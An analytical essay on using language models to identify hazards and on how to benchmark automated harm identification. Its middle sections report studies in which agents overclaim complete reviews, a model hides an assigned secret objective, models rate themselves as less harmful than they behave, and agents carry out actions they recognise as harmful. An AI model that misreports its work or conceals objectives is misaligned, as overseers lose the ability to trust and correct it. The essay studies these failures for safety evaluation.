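Some hazards exist only when several things are slightly wrong at once. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested this with sensor readings from indoor air. For substances with similar effects on the body, safety specialists divide each concentration by its limit and add the results:

combined exposure = *C1* ÷ *L1* + *C2* ÷ *L2* + … + *Cn* ÷ *Ln*

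A total above 1 is a cause for concern even if no substance exceeds its own limit. In one of Iqbal's examples, carbon monoxide is at 56 parts per million with a limit of 70, carbon dioxide is at 1,640 with a limit of 2,000, and fine dust and solvent vapours are each at about 80% of their limits. The total is 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23.

The test used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B, all old models by the paper's date, May 2026. Each cell shows the lowest and highest score among the five.

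| What the model had to do | One reading over its limit | Several raised, none over |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each reading with its limit | 0.975–1.000 | 0.000–0.292 |
| Decide whether anyone should take precautions | 0.017–0.242 | 0.000–0.208 |
| Recommend the right action | 0.076–0.769 | 0.000–0.592 |

Iqbal concludes that the models rarely or never warned about combined hazards, and reports that they typically listed each reading as within its safe range and declared the room safe. The middle row comes closest to measuring coverage, but it only weakly supports Iqbal's conclusion, because the models scored almost as badly when one reading was plainly over its limit. Iqbal explains that the marking was strict and that models lost credit for giving their verdict and reason in separate sentences.

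The first row is also odd because the best model scored only 0.292, even though "within safe range" is the correct answer for every sensor when no reading is over its limit. This suggests the automatic marking missed correct answers, although Iqbal checked 30 responses by hand and found no errors. In the last row, which is the most informative, Gemini's score for recommending the right action fell from 0.769 to 0.167, which fits Iqbal's conclusion, but DeepSeek's fell only from 0.764 to 0.592.

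The reference answers are also questionable, because carbon monoxide and dust affect the body in different ways and adding them up may overstate the danger. Iqbal recommends that a specialist check the answers. The test gives some reason to suspect that these models overlook combined hazards, but it can't show how often.

### What models tend to leave out

The models in these studies most often left out what happens between the parts of a system. Bard described what happens in the emergency department and in radiology but left out the journey from one to the other. Kaya and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not analyze the system as a whole, and the models in Iqbal's study mostly assessed each reading separately. Each result is weak evidence by itself, and none comes from a current model. But the studies used different tasks and methods, and it is hard to think of a flaw that would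 explain all three results.

Models also leave out details of the setting. *SAFARI* found that they often omit bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic when describing an accident. These details were often in the prompt, unlike the missing journey to the scanner. *SAFARI* is the best evidence about recent models because it tested nine of them and the researchers inspected the errors by hand.

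There is less evidence about how well language models describe the way people actually work. When Sujan and colleagues asked Bard how the hospital's work might vary, its answer mostly covered errors, misunderstandings and people not following the rules. It included little about reasonable trade-offs, such as a radiologist leaving new requests waiting to finish a difficult report without interruption. This was one conversation with an early chatbot, but the gap matters for a home-care robot because a carer with three other patients to visit will make the same kind of trade-off every day.

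The studies disagree about which social harms models overlook. GPT-4 named few governance problems and many economic ones. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, GPT-3 gave fewer examples of legal harms, damage to reputations and harm from stereotypes than the crowd did. These differences probably depend as much on the prompt and the reference list as on the model.

An analyst could pair the grid's cells to cover some of the hazards that arise between parts. The 48 cells for the home-care robot form 1,128 pairs, such as the carer stopping a lift too soon while the software moves the robot too early. A team would never get through them all, but a model could in an afternoon. At 37% precision, the best result in Lee and colleagues' HAZOP test, people would then have to find and reject about 710 invalid hazards. It would be more practical to start with the pairs in which two controllers can act on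 the robot at once.

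## When an AI system lists the harms it could itself cause

Suppose the language model that writes the hazard list for the home-care robot also controls the robot. If the model doesn't associate an oxygen tube with danger, it will probably leave the tube off the list and fail to steer the arm around it. A separate analyst might miss different hazards from the ones the controller mishandles. If the analyst misses 30% of hazards and the controller independently mishandles 30%, then 9% are both unlisted and mishandled. If one model does both jobs and fails on the same 30% each time, the figure is 30%.

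### A safety tool that analyses itself

Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools as a class, including their own program. The controllers were the language model, the automatic checks on its output, the step that compares several models' answers, the gate that stops a faulty report from leaving the program, and the engineer on call. They asked how each could act unsafely and derived eight governance principles, such as logging every model call, recording which model version ran, and treating the system description as data rather than instructions. A separate set of 21 behavioural principles covers how the tool writes an analysis, including a ban on inventing safety standards.

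The researchers tested whether the tool would arrive at these principles itself by giving it a 227-word description of its own design, with all 29 principles included in the prompt. They then searched by keyword for signs of each principle in the hazards, unsafe actions and safety constraints that the models wrote.

| Models | Behavioural principles found (of 21) | Governance principles found (of 8) |
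|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

The stronger pair also found 17 and 8 for a second tool, a code-review assistant whose description never mentioned logs, version records or malicious instructions. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability, not the wording of the principles, sets the limit.

That conclusion has two problems. When the researchers lengthened the description to 490 words, adding detail but no new components, the weaker pair also found all eight governance principles, so more information about the system helped as much as a stronger model. The prompt also contained most of the answers, since seven of the eight principles were instructions to list a particular unsafe action. The stronger pair may only have been better at following instructions.

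The runs with an empty prompt are therefore more informative. Without any principles to copy, the weaker pair found 6 of the 8, more than with any of the other four prompts. Tetteh and colleagues take this to mean that the hazards follow from the design of an AI tool, whether or not anyone names them in advance. This is plausible, but the count of 6 is uncertain. Over three repeats, the average was 4.7 with the empty prompt and 3.0 with the full one. The empty prompt also produced about 50% more unsafe actions, which gave the keyword search more text to match. When GPT-4o judged the original runs instead, it found 2 of the 8 principles with the empty prompt and none with the others.

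In an earlier exploratory run, by contrast, coverage rose as the prompt grew stronger and reached all eight principles only with the fullest version. The researchers report that this pattern disappeared when they fixed the random seed and set the sampling randomness to zero. Running the two better models with an empty prompt would help show how much they derived on their own.

As a control, the researchers analysed three systems without a language model: an automatic brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The weaker pair scored 0 of 8 on all three with the full prompt, so the keyword search doesn't respond to every long safety analysis. That result held only for the weaker pair, as Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.7 of 8 on the infusion pump. Some of those matches could be legitimate, because a pump also needs a record of what it did and protection against tampering.

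### Agreement with itself

Even a perfect score would mean little about coverage, because the reference principles came from the same kind of analysis as the list under test. Tetteh and colleagues describe the process as a loop. Let *C* be the current set of principles and Φ(*C*) the governance principles that the tool finds when it analyses itself under *C*. Then

next *C* = *C* ∪ Φ(*C*)

The loop stops when the analysis adds nothing new, and the researchers treat the score of 8 out of 8 as a sign that it has reached that point. But the keyword search looks for only eight governance principles. It would not count a ninth if the tool found one, so a set that contains those eight will look complete even if others are missing. The researchers acknowledge that a more detailed measure could find more. For example, a self-analysis could score 8 out of 8 and still omit the possibility that engineers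 gradually stop reading the reports because most of them are fine.

At least one of the eight also partly reflects hindsight. An early version of the program compared hazards by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. That fault led to the principle about matching by meaning. Faults that appear after the list is frozen would be a fairer test.

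The precision of the self-analysis is also doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots for unsafe actions and marked none as not applicable. Some entries are probably padding, because "stopped too soon" hardly makes sense for a single decision such as overriding the export gate.

### What models can predict about their own behaviour

Tetteh's list mainly covers the program around the model. A list of what the model itself might do raises a further difficulty, because a hazard can be missing for three reasons, each needing a different remedy. The model may lack knowledge of its own behaviour, not think of the hazard, or leave out something it could report.

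Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well AI models can predict their own behaviour. They ran nine behavioural evaluations on twelve models, counting three frontier models twice, once with written reasoning and once without. One evaluation measured, for each academic subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. The researchers then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated how well its predictions correlated with its behaviour.

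| What the model had to go on | Questions about itself | Questions about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Models did no better when asked about themselves. A model given a record of its own past behaviour scored 0.19 when predicting its own behaviour, while a separate model given the same record scored 0.28. Using the average behaviour of the other models as the prediction scored 0.53. Frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

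A hazard list has to name failures, not say how often they happen, so an AI system can write entries such as "may abandon a correct answer under pressure" from general knowledge of AI assistants. It is most likely to omit hazards peculiar to its own model. In tests of whether agents break a policy, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was at most 0.08.

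Other experiments have found more self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews one in which researchers trained models to weigh the features of a choice in arbitrary ways. The models' reports of those weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real ones, compared with close to zero for guesses by untrained models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models trained into harmful behaviour rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did, whose self-ratings were near zero.

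A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. The findings probably conflict partly because studies ask models different kinds of questions. It is easier for a model to explain its answer to one prompt, or to report a strong trait that training has just instilled, than to predict its behavior across many situations, which a hazard list requires.

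### Hazards that never come up

A model can also have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it because nothing in the prompt points to the hazard. When Tetteh and colleagues cut their tool's description to 66 words, the shorter version still mentioned the log of model calls but not the step that compares models. The resulting analysis included the principle about logging but omitted the one about comparison.

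Giving the model all of its design files may not be enough, because it may not read them all. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within every model's memory for a single task. Agents failed to cover at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although a file counted as covered if a single line unique to it reached the agent.

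In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent wrote a misleading final report, either claiming a complete review or not disclosing the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones hadn't reliably produced the behaviour, so the rates would be lower on easy reviews.

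Agents seem to have left most of the missed defects unreported because they hadn't read the evidence, not because they were concealing it. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time when it hadn't. When a model writes its own hazard list, a record of which files it opened is therefore more useful than its statement that it checked everything.

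### Hazards that a model could report but doesn't

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) studied withholding directly in *Spilling the Beans*. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a hidden objective, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told it to keep the objective secret. When questioned afterwards, it never admitted to having one. They then trained it on 770 short exchanges in which a model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and says truthfully whether the answer was right. After this training, its answers identified the runs with a hidden objective almost perfectly, and the F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98.

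Since the model had been ordered to conceal information, the experiment can't show how often models do so unprompted. It does show that a model can deny something while having the information needed to answer truthfully. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that training makes models reluctant to describe themselves as "harmful" or "unsafe". A model asked to list the harms it could cause has to describe itself that way.

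Blandfort and Pawar found a similar reluctance in models that had not been told to conceal anything. In evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In one test of misuse under pressure, they said they would not do it in any situation. When asked about AI agents in general, the same models gave varied answers that partly tracked their own behaviour.

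This suggests an easy check on a self-written list. An evaluator could ask for the hazards of "an AI assistant with this design" in one session and for "your" hazards in another. Any hazard that appears only on the general list is one the model could have listed for itself. Nobody seems to have tried this with hazard lists, but Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question as equally accurate and less flattering.

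### Naming a harm and causing it anyway

GPT-4.1 still carried out its hidden objectives after being trained to disclose them, with no significant change in its success rate. Several other studies have found the same gap between what a model can report about an action and what it does.

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, using tasks where the harm becomes clear only when facts from different screens are combined. Each harmful task had a harmless counterpart. When asked whether the action should go ahead, agents that reasoned in writing said no for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. They could usually tell the two apart, but still confirmed harmful actions when doing the tasks themselves.

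Asking the agent about an action just before it acted helped somewhat. The researchers replayed runs up to the page where one more click would confirm a booking, then asked whether to go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points when the crucial fact was in the site record on screen. When the agent had read the fact in an email several screens earlier, it objected in only 2–14% of cases. If a fact loses its influence within a few screens, a hazard list that the model wrote before deployment will probably have little influence on its actions.

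*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets, then asked each model to judge its own runs. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't misbehave in any run. The other ten models misbehaved in 275 runs and judged 233 of these (85%) unethical, with shares ranging from 67% for Llama 4 Maverick to 96% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Recognising a violation afterwards is easier than foreseeing it, so these models might not have listed the same violations in advance, but ignorance of the rules can't explain most of what they did.

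*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes the same split between a model's judgement as an observer and its choices as the agent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examines an incident during a UK AI Security Institute test, reports that a model often took an action even where it said, when asked directly, that the action would harm real people. People are inconsistent in this way too, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas did not predict decisions in real ones. A correct list of harms therefore does not show that the model will avoid them.

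### The case for asking anyway

A model's own list of possible harms can still be useful to the people who build safeguards around the model, and it costs very little to produce. Tetteh and colleagues' experiments cost tens of dollars in total, while each defence contractor spent about 350 hours on hazard identification.

A developer can also repeat the analysis whenever the prompt, the tools or the model version changes, while no team of engineers could repeat it every week. Differences between two lists are easier to interpret if the model gives consistent results when nothing has changed. In three repeats, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe actions every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 with a standard deviation of 17. Both models recovered all eight governance principles in every repeat, but the prompt had supplied them.

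The system's developer can give the model source code, internal instructions and records of past failures that outside reviewers may never see. Those details matter, as the longer description of Tetteh's tool showed. But the advantage comes from the files, which a different model inside the same company could also read. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, the separate model made better use of the record than the model the record described. It would be sensible to have both models write a list.

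Items on such a list are most useful when someone turns them into instructions or checks. Tetteh and colleagues tested their tool on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing a standard that doesn't exist. With the 21 behavioural principles in the prompt, its average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, on a scale the researchers wrote themselves. Adding the eight governance principles to the prompt made no measurable difference, but the tool enforces those in its code. If an analysis fails the automatic checks, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are fixed or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them.

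## Designing a benchmark for automated harm identification

No published study seems to have collected lists of one system's possible harms from several human teams and several AI systems, then checked all the lists against later incidents. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, could do this. Most of the parts already exist in other fields, particularly the testing of search engines and of programs that look for security flaws.

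### Fixing the task

The benchmark's builders first write a description of each system and freeze it, so that everyone works from the same document. For the home-care robot, the description would include the drawings, the robot's tasks, and the people who live in or visit the home. It would also state the boundary and the kinds of harm to look for. Otherwise, a team that looked only for injuries would lose marks for leaving out privacy harms.

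The description should include some facts whose relevance only a careful reader would notice. For example, if one line in the woman's profile mentions that she uses oxygen, an AI that leaves out the oxygen tube has missed a hazard it had the information to find. If the description never mentions oxygen, the same omission shows only that the AI did not guess she uses it. The person who writes the description should not have seen a hazard list for the system, because they might include a detail for every hazard on it and give the answers away.

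Human teams also ask questions, as the seven teams at the ammonia store did in a long session with people from the plant. The benchmark's builders should add the answers to the description before giving it to any AI, so that the human teams don't know more than the AI does.

### Building the reference list

Several human teams then analyse each system without seeing one another's work or any AI output. One team is not enough, because the two hospital teams each covered less than 40% of the other's failures. Four teams that each find half the hazards will together find 94% of them if all the hazards are equally hard to find. In the earlier example of a robot with 50 easy and 50 hard hazards, four teams would find only 67%. Giving the teams different methods should help, as should including people such as carers, who know things that engineers do not.

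Evaluators call the combined list a pool. A panel of experts who wrote none of the lists merges duplicates and rejects invalid items to produce the reference list. The panel should not know who wrote each item. That probably means rewording every item in one style, because people can often recognise a language model's prose.

The human teams have an advantage over an AI because the reference list is built from their own findings. Suppose the list has 50 hazards, and one team found 30 of them, including 6 that no other team found. That team covered 60% of the full list, but only 24 of the 44 hazards that other teams found, or 55%. The lower figure is the fairer human baseline for an AI that contributed nothing to the list.

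### When the AI finds something new

Suppose an AI now lists 120 items for the same system. Of these, 35 match hazards on the reference list. The panel judges another 20 to be valid hazards that every human team missed, and the remaining 65 are invalid or duplicates. The 20 new hazards belong on the reference list, which grows from 50 to 70.

| | Against the human teams' list | After the 20 new hazards join |
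|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 35 ÷ 50 = 70% | 55 ÷ 70 = 79% |
| Precision | 35 ÷ 120 = 29% | 55 ÷ 120 = 46% |

The AI's list is the same in both columns. Let *R* be the length of the reference list, *m* the number of matches and *v* the number of new valid hazards. The AI's coverage changes from *m* ÷ *R* to

(*m* + *v*) ÷ (*R* + *v*)

Adding a contributor's own finds to the list raises its coverage or leaves it unchanged, because *m* is at most *R*. The coverage of an AI that found none of the new hazards falls to *m* ÷ (*R* + *v*).

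People who test search engines have known about this effect for decades. Nobody can read half a million documents to decide which ones answer a query. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) credits Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen with pooling, in which evaluators collect the top results from many search engines and judge only those. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin explain in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) that the evaluators then treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant. A new search engine therefore gets no credit for finding good documents that nobody has judged.

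The same thing would happen to a second AI tested later. Suppose AI B also matches 35 of the original 50 hazards and finds 20 valid new ones, none of which the first system, AI A, found.

| Reference list | AI A's coverage | AI B's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The human teams' 50 hazards | 70% | 70% |
| With AI A's 20 added | 79% | 50% |
| With AI B's 20 added as well | 61% | 61% |

The two systems are equally good, but the middle row makes AI A look far better. To avoid this, the panel has to judge the new items from every system and then recalculate all the scores. Coverage figures can be compared only if they are based on the same version of the reference list.

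Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured this penalty with 11 search systems on four collections of documents. For one family of systems at a time, they treated the documents only that family had found as irrelevant. This caused 19 pairs of systems to swap order in the rankings, 18 of them in two of the collections. Judging the missing documents restored the original order of all 19 pairs. That was guaranteed, because the full pool defined the correct order, but the experiment does show that the penalty can be large in one collection and absent in another. Builders of a hazard benchmark could run the same test on their own pool.

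Judging each new system's items need not take much work. The 11 search systems had so many results in common that pooling saved 66% of the judgements. Pooling would probably save less on hazard lists, because someone would first have to match entries that describe the same hazard in different words, whereas search engines return identical documents.

Even when every item has been judged, the ranking of AIs by their average score across several systems can change as the pool grows. Suppose AI A finds 8 of 10 hazards for a robot and 4 of 10 for an infusion pump, an average of 60%, while AI B finds 5 for the robot and 6 for the pump, an average of 55%. Other contributors then add 10 robot hazards that neither AI had listed. AI A's average falls to 40% and AI B's to 42.5%, putting AI B ahead. Nelson and colleagues looked for such reversals by adding their search systems to the pool in 500 random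 orders. They found reversals only between search systems whose final scores differed by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hazard benchmarks would have far fewer tasks than those search collections had queries, so larger reversals are possible.

Sometimes nobody will have time to judge the AI's 85 unmatched items. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes three ways to treat unjudged results and warns that all of them have drawbacks. Counting the 85 items as wrong gives a precision of 29%. Dropping them gives 100% however poor the list is, because only matched items remain. Reporting the full range gives 29% to 100% for precision and 70% to 89% for coverage. This avoids assumptions about the unjudged items, but the range is too wide to be of much use. Judging a random sample would narrow it with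 little work. If 4 of 17 sampled items are valid, then about 20 of the 85 probably are, although the panel would still not know which unsampled items to add to the reference list.

### Comparing lists of equal length or cost

The AI found 35 of the 50 hazards, or 70%, with a list of 120 items. The human team found 30 and may have needed only 45 items. If the AI's matches are spread evenly through its list, its first 45 items contain about 13 of them, or 26% of the hazards. If the AI put its best items first, the same 45 could contain all 35. The benchmark should therefore ask every team and every AI to rank its items by importance, and should report coverage after the first 10, 25, 50 and 100.

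Limiting the list's length has the side effect of rewarding broad entries. An AI allowed only ten entries might write "collision" instead of naming the ways one could happen. The panel should give no credit for an entry too broad for a designer to act on.

Comparing lists at equal review time is closer to the decision a company has to make. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes per item. The list of 120 items takes 6 hours to review and contains 35 of the 50 reference hazards, or 70%. Another AI writes 1,000 items that cover 48 of the hazards, or 96%, but take 50 hours to review. Finding the 13 additional hazards therefore takes 44 more hours, or about 3.4 hours each. That may be worth the time for a robot that lifts frail people, but a benchmark that reported only coverage would leave out the difference in review time. A comparison with people should also count the time they spend writing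 their list.

Another option is to subtract points for bad items. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software, did this to discourage spam. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that a system lost almost none of its score on a challenge if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if half were, and 13% if 40% were. The penalty was mild, but it still kept one team from finishing second. The right penalty for a hazard list depends on how much a reviewer's time costs and how much harm a missed hazard would do, so it seems better to publish coverage and precision separately and let readers weigh them.

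### Matching and scoring

The builders have to fix the matching rule before they see any AI's list. A rule with several levels works better than a single threshold. *From Sports to Safety* (2026), which tests whether models can warn of accidents in videos, scores each answer on whether the model warned of a hazard at all, named the right source, and explained the direct physical cause. A model can earn each point only if it has earned the one before.

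In a written list, an entry at the lowest level might be that the robot's arm could hurt the woman. A middle-level entry would include her oxygen tube, and an entry at the highest level would include how the harm happens, with the arm pulling the tube off as it lifts. The highest level is the most useful to a designer but the hardest to score. In the video test, people agreed with the automatic judge on 94% of answers to the first question, 91% to the second and 83% to the third. Publishing coverage at every level would let readers see how much of a score comes from vague entries.

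One overall figure can also hide a weakness in one kind of harm. The 35 hazards that the AI found might break down like this:

| Kind of harm | On the reference list | Found by the AI | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries from the machine itself | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Injuries from mistakes and misuse | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Loss of privacy, loneliness and other social harms | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| All | 50 | 35 | 70% |

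Gaps this large do occur in practice. The company filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied covered most system failures but almost no social harms.

The benchmark should also weight hazards by severity. Experts often disagree about severity, so several people should rate each hazard separately. The builders can then calculate weighted coverage from each person's ratings and publish the range. A simpler figure is the coverage of hazards that most raters think could kill or permanently injure someone. If the AI missed two of five such hazards, that should probably matter more to a care home than an overall coverage of 70%.

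### Incidents that the model cannot have read about

Later incidents can reveal hazards that every team and every AI missed. Adding these hazards to the benchmark gives a fair test only if the AI did not learn about the incidents in training. Researchers call such prior exposure contamination. A model that has read about a robot pulling off a patient's oxygen tube can list that hazard without foresight. General knowledge that robots catch on cables and tubes does not make the test unfair, because human experts also rely on that kind of experience.

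Incidents held back from one part of a system may still be in the model's training data. Mascia and colleagues set aside some of NASA's aviation reports to test their generated scenarios. But NASA publishes these reports, so the language models could have read the ones set aside during training.

A holdout based on time is safer. The evaluator uses only incidents that began after the model's training data ends, and turns off web search while the model writes its list. This requires reliable dates, which are often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents and used the database's date for the rest. The database's date is often months late, so it would not work for this holdout.

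An incident is also not a fair test of a model whose training data may include it. Incidents from the second half of 2026 can test a model whose training data ends in June 2026, but not one whose data runs to June 2027. One solution is to collect the lists in advance. Whenever a developer releases a model, the evaluators have it write a list for every system in the benchmark and store the lists with a date. They can then score each list against later incidents, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. Public incident records have biases, such as overrepresenting dramatic failures, but these would at least affect all the lists for the same system.

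The descriptions and reference lists can also leak into training data, so the builders should keep some private and replace them from time to time.

### RiskLens and its later products

*RiskLens* gives an example of a later-period holdout. It presents a tool that finds past AI incidents that may be relevant to a new AI product, based on the product's description. The tool checks whether the product and each incident match on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users, and combines the matches with a measure of how similar the two descriptions are. For an email marketing product, RiskLens chose an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions chose one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

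The researchers trained the tool on 9,688 products and 346 incidents from May 2023 to October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026. GPT-4o compared the tool's top incident with the simpler method's and chose the tool's for 128 of the 150 products (85.3%), compared with 86.2% for products from the earlier period. The advantage held even though the market had changed considerably, with autonomous agents rising from 1% of products to 18%.

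It is less clear what the tool is good at. GPT-4o had also produced the relevance scores used to train the tool, so the test mainly shows that the tool still matched GPT-4o's relevance judgments on later products. One author checked 50 comparisons from the earlier test and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them (κ = 0.71), which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The test also covered only which of two incidents was more relevant, and a tool can win such a comparison when both incidents are poor choices.

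For a hazard benchmark, the more important limit is that the tool ranks incidents already recorded, so it cannot find a new harm. Nobody checked whether the incidents it chose resembled what later went wrong with the 150 products the researchers held back. To test foresight, a benchmark has to hold back the harms instead.

### Planted faults

Another way to get a known answer is to put a fault into the design on purpose. The benchmark's builders could take a finished design for the robot and remove the check that stops it from lifting when the battery is low. They know which hazard follows, so they can check whether an AI lists it.

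A model might list a flat battery as a hazard for every robot, whatever the design. Each description with a planted fault therefore needs a control, which is the same description with the safeguard still in place. If a model lists the lift stopping halfway as an open hazard in 80% of runs with the fault and 60% of runs without it, the fault accounts for only 20 of the 80 percentage points.

The AI Cyber Challenge used planted faults on a large scale. According to Zhang and colleagues, its final round in August 2025 had 63 known flaws in real software projects. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelled on old bugs, so that they would not be in the AI systems' training data. DARPA, the defence research agency that ran the competition, reports that the systems together found 54 planted flaws, about 86% of the 63. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

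If planted and real flaws were equally hard to find, the 18 real flaws found would also be about 86% of the total, which would be 21, with only 3 left to find. That total is hard to believe for 24 software projects, one of which has 4.9 million lines of code. If the real flaws were ten times as hard to find, there would be about 210. The competition's results cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

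Planted faults are probably easier to find than naturally occurring ones. Somebody had to think of them, so they exclude hazards that nobody would think of, and people tend to copy faults they have seen before. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzing program without a language model, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. Their task was easier than the competition because they had pointed the program at the right parts of the code, but the result suggests that about half the flaws needed no new technique.

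A planted fault can also leave clues to where it is. In the challenges where systems had to examine a recent code change, the changes with a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without one were 3,200 to more than a million. A system that noticed the difference in length could have guessed which changes to search. In a robot's design documents, removing a safeguard might leave a gap in the numbering or a contradiction between pages.

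Real hazards often cannot be traced to a single place in a design. The hazard of the walking frame obstructing medical staff did not come from a mistake in any one drawing, and nobody could have planted it by changing a line. Planted faults therefore work best as a minimum standard. An AI that misses many of them is not ready for use, but an AI could find them all and still miss many real hazards.

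### Three objections to any such benchmark

Siddique argues that safety analysis is harder to benchmark than programming. Code passes its tests or fails them, but a safety analysis rarely has one correct answer that a program can check. He gives three reasons and considers them permanent.

One objection is that the right answer depends on context. In Siddique's example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is of low severity in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. A benchmark can deal with much of this by including the context in the description and treating the factory, the clinic and the home as separate tasks. *SAFARI* does something similar by placing one car malfunction in thousands of specific traffic situations, and its two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the answers. However,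 they were reviewing existing analyses and would probably have agreed less if they had started from nothing. The objection is also a smaller problem for coverage than for weighted coverage, because the arm's movement belongs on the hazard list in all three places and only its severity changes.

His second reason is that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis contains every failure. He is right, so no benchmark can measure coverage of all the hazards that exist. But evaluators can often tell which of two systems is better without a complete reference list. Voorhees and colleagues tested this on a collection of about 525,000 documents from 1999. They had assessors judge 3,842 more documents, which came from modern search methods and from older entries that had never contributed to the pool. Only 158 were relevant. Adding them hardly changed the ranking of 134 sets of results,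 and the correlation between the old and new rankings was above 0.99.

Pooling may be less reliable for hazard benchmarks. The 1999 pool drew on 71 sets of results, and those that people had improved by hand contributed most of the relevant documents that no other group had found. A pool from four human teams is much smaller, and an AI can list a hazard that no one has thought of, while a search engine can only return documents from the collection. Voorhees and colleagues also warn that the usual checks on a pool rely on the systems that built it and can overlook "unknown unknowns". The later incidents would reveal some of these, but only after the harm had occurred.

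The remaining objection is that experts legitimately disagree. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. Some of that disagreement is harmless to a benchmark, because a good matching rule will pair the same hazards even when two trees arrange them differently. Disagreement about whether something is a hazard at all is harder to handle.

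Disagreement between judges may matter less for comparing systems than for judging any single item. Nelson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 18,870 search results. The two models disagreed on 27% of the results, but rankings of the 11 search systems based on each model's judgements put 89% of pairs of systems in the same order. This is only partly reassuring, since both judges were language models and may share biases that safety engineers don't have. A hazard benchmark could test whether disagreement between experts changes the rankings by scoring every AI separately with each panel member's judgements. It should rank one AI above another only if that AI scores higher under every expert's judgements, and otherwise report a tie.

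Siddique's objections therefore seem decisive against a benchmark that would certify a list as complete, but they are much weaker against one that compares an AI with other systems and with human teams on the same task.

### What exists and what it would cost to build the rest

| Part | Closest existing example | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen descriptions with expert answers | *SAFARI*, for one car malfunction | Complete hazard lists for whole systems |
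| Independent human teams | The defence, hospital and ammonia studies | Teams and AI systems working on the same description |
| Pooling and judging new finds | Search-engine tests | Pools of hazards |
| Matching at several levels | *From Sports to Safety*, for videos | Written hazard lists |
| Holdouts based on time | *RiskLens*, for later products | AI-written lists stored before the incidents happen |
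| Planted faults | The AI Cyber Challenge, for software | Designs of physical systems and their use |

The human teams would require the most work. At 350 hours per team, as in the defence project, four teams would need 1,400 hours for one system and 14,000 hours for ten, or about eight years of work for one person. The hospital teams needed much less time. Each had seven people in four 90-minute meetings, a total of 42 hours, so four teams would need about 1,700 hours for ten systems, or roughly one year of work for one person. But those short meetings also produced the lists that agreed least, so a reference list made in less time would probably have more gaps.

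Testing another AI would take little work once the reference lists exist. At three minutes per item, two panel members could each judge 85 unmatched items in a little over four hours.
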